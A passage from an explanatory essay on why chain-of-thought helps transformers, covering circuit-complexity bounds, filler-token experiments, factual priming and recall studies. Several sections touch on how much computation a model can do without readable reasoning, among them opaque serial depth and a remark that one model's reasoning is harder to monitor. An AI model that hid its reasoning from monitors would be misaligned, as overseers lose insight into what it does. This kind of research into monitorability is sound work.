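$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

Most of the results in the table come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Both papers assume a fixed number of layers, and the versions of their results given here also assume internal numbers with about $\log n$ bits.

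| Number of written steps | What the transformer can solve | Consequence for the examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Coin flips, but not the five-object swaps if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | The same |
| About $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some more | The swaps, with one step for each |
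| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ | Any calculation with a reasonably fast method |

Logarithmic steps add so little because there are few possible texts of that length. If each token is a 0 or a 1 and $n$ is 1,000, ten tokens (roughly $\log_2 n$) can form only 1,024 texts. A circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one the transformer would write, so simulating the steps makes the circuit larger but hardly any deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal originally proved only that problems solved with logarithmic steps lie within $\mathsf{L}$, and they could not find a concrete problem on which such steps would help.

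For $t(n)$ steps in general, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems a transformer can solve with that many written steps, $\mathsf{TIME}$ is what a Turing machine can solve in the given time, and the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. On the left, the transformer imitates the machine, with one token for each of its steps. On the right, the machine imitates the transformer. When $t(n)$ can be any power of $n$, both sides become $\mathsf{P}$.

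A Turing machine can rewrite its tape, but a transformer can only add to its text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain how the proof works around this limit. Each token records what the machine did at one step, including how it moved along the tape. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves to find that position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

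Li and colleagues instead imitate a circuit, proving that $T$ written steps are enough to carry out any circuit with $T$ gates, again with one token per gate. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of the gate's two inputs in the text, works out the output and writes it down. Inside a single pass, a late gate could be computed only after all the gates before it. Once the earlier values are in the text, the next pass can read them immediately, which Li and colleagues describe as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

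In these constructions, the written steps both store state and add computation. Extra passes help because each can start from an earlier pass's result, so the theorems support a combination of the stored-state and added-computation views.

### The unproved assumptions

Most researchers believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, but nobody has proved it. If the two were equal, fixed-depth circuits could solve the swap problem for lists of any length, and the argument that a transformer needs written steps for it would fail. Other results depend on similar assumptions. The claim that a logarithmic number of steps isn't enough to determine whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links depends on the assumption that this problem needs more memory than $\mathsf{L}$ allows.

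In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals $\mathsf{P}$ as an open question. The assumption that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$ was therefore also unproved, because a proof of it would have shown that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does not equal $\mathsf{P}$.

Two months later, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), an OpenAI proof disproved a better-known assumption in complexity theory, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The theorems about written steps don't rely on this hypothesis. The new algorithm is faster than the hypothesis allowed, but its running time still grows faster than any power of $n$. The result also concerns how long a very hard problem takes, whereas the swap problem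 is easy and the open question is how much of it can be done in parallel.

One version of the result needs no unproven assumption. If the network's internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do in practice, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer without written steps falls within $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which is $\mathsf{TC}^0$ without the MAJORITY gates. Mathematicians have proved that such circuits can't even follow the coin once the list of flips is long enough, so written steps provably add power in this setting. But Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that a network with so few bits can't spread its attention evenly over a long text, so some of the difference comes from rounding rather than a lack of depth.

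The positive results also use idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal simplify how attention works and slightly modify the standard design, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

### What a transformer could do and what training finds

These theorems address whether a suitable network exists, but not whether training would produce it. They also concern the worst case, so a problem can be formally beyond a single pass even if a model could answer nearly every instance people ask about. And because they describe what happens as $n$ grows without bound, they don't limit what a model can do with a list of six swaps. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

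Written steps can help even on tasks that could be done in parallel. Circuits of fixed depth can multiply and divide long numbers, a fact behind the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ bound that Li and colleagues cite. So multiplication, where written steps help enormously, isn't inherently serial in the sense of the theorems. Yet the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained to multiply directly began to fail at three digits. Fixed-depth circuits can also count, but counting was the task where o3-mini beat GPT-4o by the most in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A model could likewise judge the suspects in a murder mystery in parallel, yet GPT-4o gained from written steps on those stories. In all these cases, written steps seem to help because the models never learned the parallel method, and going one step at a time is easier to learn.

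Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on problems that included rearranging five objects. Some models learned to write the partial results before answering. Others were trained with the same partial results as the correct outputs at each position, but couldn't write them down and read them back. This second group controls for the extra information that written steps provide in training, which was one possible explanation for why some models benefited from traces of the wrong maze. On the five-object problem, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions, and only those with written steps solved it well. The researchers scored the models with written steps by whether they predicted each token of a correct chain given the tokens before it. This shows that each step was easy when the previous steps were correct,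 but doesn't test whether a model recovers from its own mistakes.

#### The best score possible without a chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, replace the worst case with an average. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on randomly drawn inputs:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x}\left[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\right]$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct answer to problem $x$, and $C$ ranges over circuits of a given fixed depth and limited size. The researchers prove that if you replace a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. They also prove that if a chain lifts a model above the ceiling, no fixed-depth process can imitate that chain well. A developer can therefore train a model to leave out padding and repetition, but can't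 compress the chain for a deep problem into a few tokens without losing accuracy.

Their main test uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The model reads a list of these rearrangements and has to give their combined result. He and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at 1 in 60, no better than guessing. The theorem about replacing the chain needs no unproved assumption, but this ceiling depends on the unproved assumption that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ. If they were equal, a fixed-depth circuit could get every answer right.

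Small transformers trained to write the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that first learned to write a chain and then had reinforcement learning, with rewards only for the final answer, scored 71% to 80% with their chains and also fell to chance level without them.

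He and colleagues also measured how far models could get in one pass. They trained these models without a chain but showed them the correct running result at every position. A two-layer model could follow about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number. The number of layers therefore does limit the models, but they can handle more than one rearrangement per layer. The shortcut of combining several rearrangements at once would help explain that.

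In another experiment, models wrote down only every second result, every third, or fewer, and none did better than guessing. The theory doesn't predict this, although He and colleagues present it as support. A chain with half as many steps still grows in proportion to the length of the list, and a four-layer model that can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass could certainly combine two. More likely, training failed to find a method that exists. The same happened on another of their tasks, where models trained without a chain reached only 25% accuracy on long lists, even though a fixed-depth circuit can get every answer right.

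### How much models do without written steps

He et al. gave the rearrangement problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing it as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt listed the effect of every rotation, so the models didn't need to know any geometry. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3% at any length.

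A four-layer transformer trained for the task could follow about 30 rotations, so depth can't explain why these much larger models failed with only four. Without a chain, they also scored no higher than 3% on two versions of the task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. One of those versions amounts to adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 60. The results confirm that the models relied on their chains, but the failures without chains probably reflect what these models had learned rather than a limit on all transformers.

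Mathematics problems require more work in a single pass when a model writes no steps. A study by He and colleagues removed the chains of four reasoning models on MATH-500 and made them answer immediately. The models got 13% to 33% of the problems right, with the largest model scoring highest. Their scores were 52 to 60 percentage points lower than with the chain. On the much harder AIME competition problems, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 set and 69 on the 2025 set.

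He and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as the part of the benchmark that a model solves without any serial computation. That is too strong, because the layers in a forward pass run one after another and most answers take several tokens to write. Kurtulush notes that even when a model answers directly, writing 32 tokens takes 32 forward passes, though the model has no room to write out its reasoning. Some of the remaining correct answers may also come from memory. However, a model trained to reason at length has had little practice at answering directly, and a model trained to answer directly might score higher.

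When the researchers kept only the first part of the chain, accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the answer. On the 2024 AIME problems, the first half contained the answer for 38% of the problems, and Qwen3-32B got 33% right. The model seems to have had little ability to finish the remaining work without writing it out. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but the model could still look for the sentence that gave the answer, so this test doesn't show that the order of the steps was unimportant when the model wrote them.

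#### Questions with two steps

Even a serial depth of two can be too much for a model that hasn't learned to connect the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models trained from scratch on general text. The models read information about people's birth years and had to answer a question by following a link and then retrieving the right year. Most scored close to chance. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

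Written steps brought no average benefit on MuSiQue in 2024, perhaps because the models could already connect the facts without them. The birth-year results make this explanation less certain for small models. But released models usually train on much more than a trillion tokens, so they may well have learned to connect facts without written steps.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests planning within a single forward pass, using problems where a model can beat guessing only by looking several steps ahead. Models of various sizes, including large pretrained ones, discovered deeper plans than earlier research had suggested they could. But they did much worse than small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on a mix that included easy, shallow problems. Those small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in one pass. As with the rotations, the larger models had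 not learned to do something that transformers can do.

#### The depth of real models

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable steps such as chain-of-thought. Researchers can calculate this measure for a given network, and the three calculated upper limits on it for the Gemma 3 models.

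Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar measure that counts basic operations on pairs of numbers. For a standard transformer, its estimate is

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values the network holds for each token and $n$ is the length of the text. The half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 48 layers, 4,096 values per token and a text of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 48 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 3,840. Doubling the number of layers would double this, but doubling the number of values would raise it by only 5%. The logarithms appear for the same reason as in the swap problem, since adding up 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds.

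A depth of several thousand doesn't mean that a model can reason through that many steps in one pass, because most of the operations counted are parts of long sums, and one useful step may take many of them. Depth is more useful for comparing designs. By Redwood's calculation, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and the figure for open models has grown little in recent years. Developers have increased serial computation mainly by having models write more.

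### Why the tasks that gain change as models improve

Model depth has grown slowly, but models have become much better at answering directly. On GSM8K, accuracy with direct answers was about 10% for the GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues used in 2022 and 59% for GPT-4o in 2024. Much of this gain probably comes from models using their layers better. A model that has learned more facts and shortcuts can do in one step what takes another model three.

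The gain grew from 30 points to 37 over those two years, because accuracy with direct answers rose but accuracy with chain-of-thought rose more. Written steps help little until a model can carry them out, as with Llama 2 7B on competition mathematics, so the gain on a task tends to grow at first as models improve. Once accuracy with written steps is close to 100%, any further improvement in direct answers reduces the gain.

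StrategyQA may already have reached that later stage in 2024, when most of the gain came from the weaker models. MATH-500 had not reached it for the models He and colleagues tested. The larger models solved more problems without a chain, but the share of problems that needed one stayed about the same. A list of tasks that benefit from chain-of-thought is therefore accurate only for particular models, and problems with few steps are the entries most likely to go out of date.

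Longer problems should keep gaining from written steps as long as models have a fixed number of layers. If a better model can follow twice as many swaps in one pass, a list three times as long will still require written steps. New designs could reduce this need more abruptly. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, and a latent reasoning model passes its internal values from one step to the next without turning them into words. Both can do more serial computation without writing it down. Redwood notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Public evidence is consistent with a deeper design being part of the reason, but the cause is unclear.

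## Gains from filler text and from recalling related facts

Researchers can test the stored-state and added-computation views directly by replacing the chain with filler text, such as a row of dots of the same length. The model keeps the extra tokens but loses the information in the text.

When He and colleagues replaced the chains on the five-object problem, accuracy fell to chance, which fits the stored-state view. But that problem's serial depth grows with the length of the list, and filler should be least useful on such problems.

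### How a row of dots can help

A transformer keeps a set of internal values for every token in the text and updates them layer by layer. At each layer, it can draw on the values for all the earlier tokens. Dots after a question therefore give the network more places to work on it. If the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the network could work out 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them where the answer begins. (The network could still work out these values again from the text alone.)

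The dots are of limited use because they stay the same whatever the network computes. When a model writes "74", the next pass can use all its layers to build on that number. If the network instead computes 74 in layer 30 while processing a dot, only the layers above layer 30 can use it. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) says that filler allows "wider" parallel computation, while chain-of-thought allows deeper sequential computation.

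*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, given filler that can grow polynomially with the problem's length, can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Transformers that answer immediately are also limited to problems in this class. Filler may therefore let a transformer solve more of the problems that split into parallel parts, such as long multiplication, but not those where the number of sequential steps must grow with the problem's length, as most researchers believe is true of the five-object swaps.

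### Early failures and a specially trained model

Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested filler text on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They replaced the model's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tasks with dots, trying lengths from zero up to that of the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on some. Real reasoning had helped much on only one task, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The other seven tasks therefore had no large gain for filler to reproduce.

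Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this was not a limit on all transformers. They used a problem called 3SUM, which gives a list of short strings of digits and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. In general, the question is whether there are three different entries with

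$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

The network can split this work among the dots because it can check each pair of entries independently. It can add a different pair at each dot, then check in the next layer whether some third entry completes the pair.

Pfau and colleagues trained small models with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 entries, accuracy was 100% with filler dots and 66% without them. The latter was close to guessing, even though the model without filler had trained for five times as many steps. On lists of six entries, models learned the task either way, so the dots helped only when the problem was too big for the network to handle without them.

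Pfau and colleagues found that the dots brought no benefit when models trained on filler alone. The models learned to use the dots only if their training also included written chains that added up the pairs one by one. When later steps in the chains depended on the results of earlier ones, the models failed to learn to use filler in eight of nine runs. Most human working is like this, so it was unclear whether a model trained on ordinary text would learn to use filler.

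### Filler in recent models

Some models did learn to use filler text. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition math problems without any reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when he added the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times worked equally well. The earliest model to show a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

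With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the same problems. The six points it gained from counting to 300 were roughly an eighth of what it gained from reasoning.

Filler helped more on questions that chain facts together. In a 2026 follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions with two links and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% with two links, but only from 5% to 7% with three. Gemini 3 Pro has no official way to turn reasoning off, so its figures depend on a workaround.

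Two studies from July 2026 extended these results to more models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, mainly using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models closely. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy in percent.

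| Study | Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer | DeepSeek V3 | Solving a short system of equations | 31 | 61 | +30 |
| Brauer | DeepSeek V3 | Adding a number to a recalled fact | 54 | 72 | +18 |
| Brauer | DeepSeek V3 | Adding two recalled facts | 21 | 24 | +3 |
| Baherwani | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 nested operations | 45.8 | 57.0 | +11.2 |
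| Baherwani | Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 71.8 | 81.8 | +10.0 |
| Baherwani | Qwen3-235B | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 nested operations | 11.0 | 9.7 | −1.3 |
| Baherwani | GLM-5 | Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 42.2 | 39.2 | −3.0 |

The benefit is real but unreliable. On nested arithmetic, only the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than three points. Baherwani and colleagues also measured a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to. They discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier.

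The choice of filler can matter too. Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication fell from about 91% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because the model wrote very long answers instead of short ones. If filler only added processing, a list of animals should work as well as a list of numbers.

Opus 4.5 probably does work on the problem while it reads the filler. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, but repeating it beforehand, when the network hadn't yet read the numbers to multiply, raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. For Qwen3-235B, in at least one setting, the gain can't have come from extra work on the problem. Counting raised its accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the network from using the problem at the filler positions. The filler might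 instead have changed how the network spread its attention over the rest of the text.

#### Intermediate results at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for traces of the computation inside the network using the logit lens, which converts the internal values at any layer into the token they would produce if that layer were the last. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

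They then tested whether the model used these values. They took 500 pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied the internal values at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

This experiment resembles the one in which Zhu and colleagues inserted false carries into written multiplications, except that the altered value was inside the network instead of in the text. It makes choosing between the views harder. Filler tokens support the added-computation view because they help even though they have no meaningful content. But the network uses the tokens to work out intermediate results and store them for later use, so storage seems important here too, although the results don't have to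 be written down.

Writing out results lets a model start each step from the previous result, which filler text can't do. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps on the equations, each value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down, and the next step began from there. When it wrote dots instead, the values appeared in the same order as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. The comparison covers only one task and is mainly visual, but it matches what we would expect from the theory.

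These results also weaken some earlier evidence against the added-computation view. The extra tokens of a written plan barely helped with arithmetic in Sprague and colleagues' tests, but few models from that time could benefit from extra tokens of any kind. A model that has learned to use filler might do better in the same experiment.

### Single facts with thinking on and off

All these tasks involve a calculation or a chain of facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked whether reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact, such as who wrote a certain book. These questions require no intermediate steps, so neither planning nor execution should matter.

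The study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. The models had to answer from memory, without search. One set of 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a test of difficult factual questions, about 90% of which take a single step to answer. The other 1,000 came from EntityQuestions and used four templates, asking for the author of a work, the maker of a product, a musician's label or a person's spouse.

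The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all the questions. A model that answers a question correctly in 2 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, which is its ordinary accuracy, and a pass@10 of about 19%. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, it would raise pass@1 but make little difference with 100 attempts. If it brings up facts that the model otherwise almost never produces, the advantage should last or grow as $k$ increases.

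Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the advantage often grew with $k$. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$. High values of $k$ can inflate scores through lucky guessing, since a model that varies its answers more is more likely to include the right one by chance. To limit this, Gekhman and colleagues chose EntityQuestions templates with a very large number of possible answers.

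They also compared simple questions with those labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. Their measure was the relative improvement from thinking, averaged over $k$ with more weight on larger values:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

The complex questions did not gain more than the simple ones, though the estimate is imprecise because there were few complex questions. The gain on simple questions still clearly needs an explanation other than breaking a problem into parts.

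#### "Let me think." and the limit on useful length

Filler text accounts for part of the gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with thinking off, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

A model might do better in thinking mode because its developers trained it more in that mode. To test this explanation, the researchers tried a short version with "Let me think." only once. The long version consistently did better, so length itself made a difference.

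On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,048 tokens long and then shrank at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the whole range of $k$.

With a single attempt, though, filler came close to matching normal reasoning. With normal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The comparison is rough because those figures come from slightly smaller sets of questions, but it suggests that repeating one meaningless sentence produced about three-quarters or more of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the model had many attempts, which suggests that the content helps most with facts the model rarely produces.

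In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, it answered 2019. With thinking on, it only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't carry out, but then gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the short one. A one-year difference in a single case could easily be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

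### Facts that bring other facts to mind

Gekhman and colleagues found few derivations in the reasoning. The model mostly listed possible answers, described how it might search, and recalled facts on the same topic. They therefore proposed a second mechanism, factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The name comes from psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

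To test this, they used another model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or stated either the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts, either in place of its reasoning in thinking mode or in the prompt with thinking off. Each condition had a control with meaningless sentences of about the same length.

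Both lists of facts did considerably better than their controls, so added computation can't explain the whole gain. On EntityQuestions, the list in thinking mode matched the model's full reasoning while using far fewer tokens. The filter had left in facts that mentioned the correct answer without linking it to the question, and these might have revealed the answer. But when the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the facts still did better than the meaningless text, though by less.

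Their main example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model this list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

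#### False facts along the way

A model that recalls related facts may recall them wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Harder questions could explain much of that difference, since they would produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared true and false reasoning on the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate with true ones and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, and they take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy.

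The evidence is weaker than it looks because chance variation in the rates would also flatten the line, and some rates are based on as few as ten attempts. Because the researchers didn't insert false facts themselves, they also can't rule out that, on a bad attempt, a model gets both the related facts and the answer wrong without one error causing the other.

False facts in the reasoning are still a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. When the researchers kept only reasoning that included recalled facts, all of them correct, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

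### Rare facts and reversed questions

Thinking can help a model recall a fact only if the model has learned it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't learned from facts it has learned but can't recall. They tested 13 models on ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, they turned thinking off, gave it the original passage up to where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the order of the passage (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

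The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Some of the gap comes from the stricter standard for recall, since a model had to pass all four tests of recall but only one of two tests of storage.

With thinking on, the models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. They also found that thinking made these models' answers more consistent across attempts, so a wider spread of guesses doesn't explain the improvement.

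Thinking helped more where recall without it was weaker. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular pages. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

Rare facts left more failures to fix, so the larger gain on them doesn't mean thinking is especially good at finding them. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking removed about 55% of its failures on rare facts and 73% on popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking removed a little over 70% of failures in both directions.

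### Memory questions beside mathematics

These gains show that written steps can also help with tasks that aren't symbolic. A question about who recorded for which label involves no formal system or calculation. But the gains don't show that recall benefits as much as mathematics does. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the same models on both. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, and MATH contains competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with thinking off and on.

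| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2, 60.1 | 24.6, 30.7 | 25.9, 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4, 55.1 | 23.1, 28.0 | 71.6, 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8, 12.7 | 6.8, 7.4 | 65.5, 64.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B gained nearly four times as much in mathematics as in trivia, while Olmo gained about 14 points in each. Olmo has only 7 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to have solved 72% of competition problems without writing out its working. It probably did this in the answer itself, as Qwen3-4B did with thinking off, which would make its gain in mathematics look too small. The same is probably true of the smallest model.

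The small gains on knowledge tests in 2024 are compatible with these results. Most of those tests were multiple-choice, and the options may give a model much of the help that recalled facts would. Calderon and colleagues found that most models had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but models had no more trouble when they could choose it from a list. The models of 2024 also had no training in long reasoning, and may have been worse at using filler or the facts they recalled.

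### Result, cue or consideration

A recalled fact could help in three ways, each of which fits a different view of how chain-of-thought works. It could be an intermediate result from which the model works out the answer. It could be a cue that helps the model recall the answer, even though the answer doesn't follow from it. Or it could be a consideration that counts for or against a possible answer.

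The narrow form of the stored-state view can explain gains from recalled facts only if those facts are intermediate results or a record of progress. Listing the kings of Nepal to find the tenth fits this description well, because the model has to keep count, and a list of the first nine shows how far it has got and who came last. If the list helps in this way, leaving out one king should often lead the model to name the wrong man.

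Most of the EntityQuestions have no such structure. A novel's date and publisher don't determine who wrote it, but they may make the text look more like the passages where the model learned the author's name. Calderon and colleagues' test of storage relies on this effect. The opening of a Wikipedia passage doesn't contain the answer, but it often lets a model complete a fact that it can't produce when asked.

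*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows how narrow such cues can be. After a model had learned a set of factual statements, its recall of them depended on how many of the request's final words matched the words that led up to the fact in training. It recalled 2% of the facts when only the last word matched and 97% when the last four did. Adding an unrelated passage before the request didn't change which requests worked.

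A training experiment also suggests that reasoning helps recall by giving the model cues. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers, and its score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and didn't read as more thorough. Often it just mentioned the correct answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right reasoning for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, whether or not a person could follow it.

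Cues don't fully fit any of the three views. The added-computation view implies that related facts help no more than filler, but they helped more. The stored-state view covers cues only if "state" means anything in the text that affects a later pass, and with a definition that broad, the view no longer predicts which tasks will gain. The deliberation view applies only to text that offers considerations, and a cue can work without giving a reason for anything.

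Accuracy alone makes it hard to tell whether a recalled fact acts as a cue or a consideration. *From Storage to Access* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier methods for not cleanly separating the effect of activating stored knowledge from that of reasoning. Even a list of facts that never mentions the correct answer might contain reasons to reject the wrong answers. False facts could do harm in any of the three roles, by giving the model a wrong value, a misleading reminder or a bad reason.

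Recalling related facts may help most with reversed questions. A model that can't say which band first played at the Boardwalk may still recognise the answer when it sees it. It could list a few Manchester bands, recall where each one first played, and reject those that don't fit, which replaces one hard question with several easier ones. That would be a simple kind of deliberation, but the model might instead write "Oasis" first and never consider another band.

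## The view that written reasoning is deliberation

A model seems to be deliberating when it lists a few Manchester bands and rules some out because of where they first played. Whether it really is depends on what deliberation requires, and philosophers have mostly asked that question about people.

### What deliberation requires

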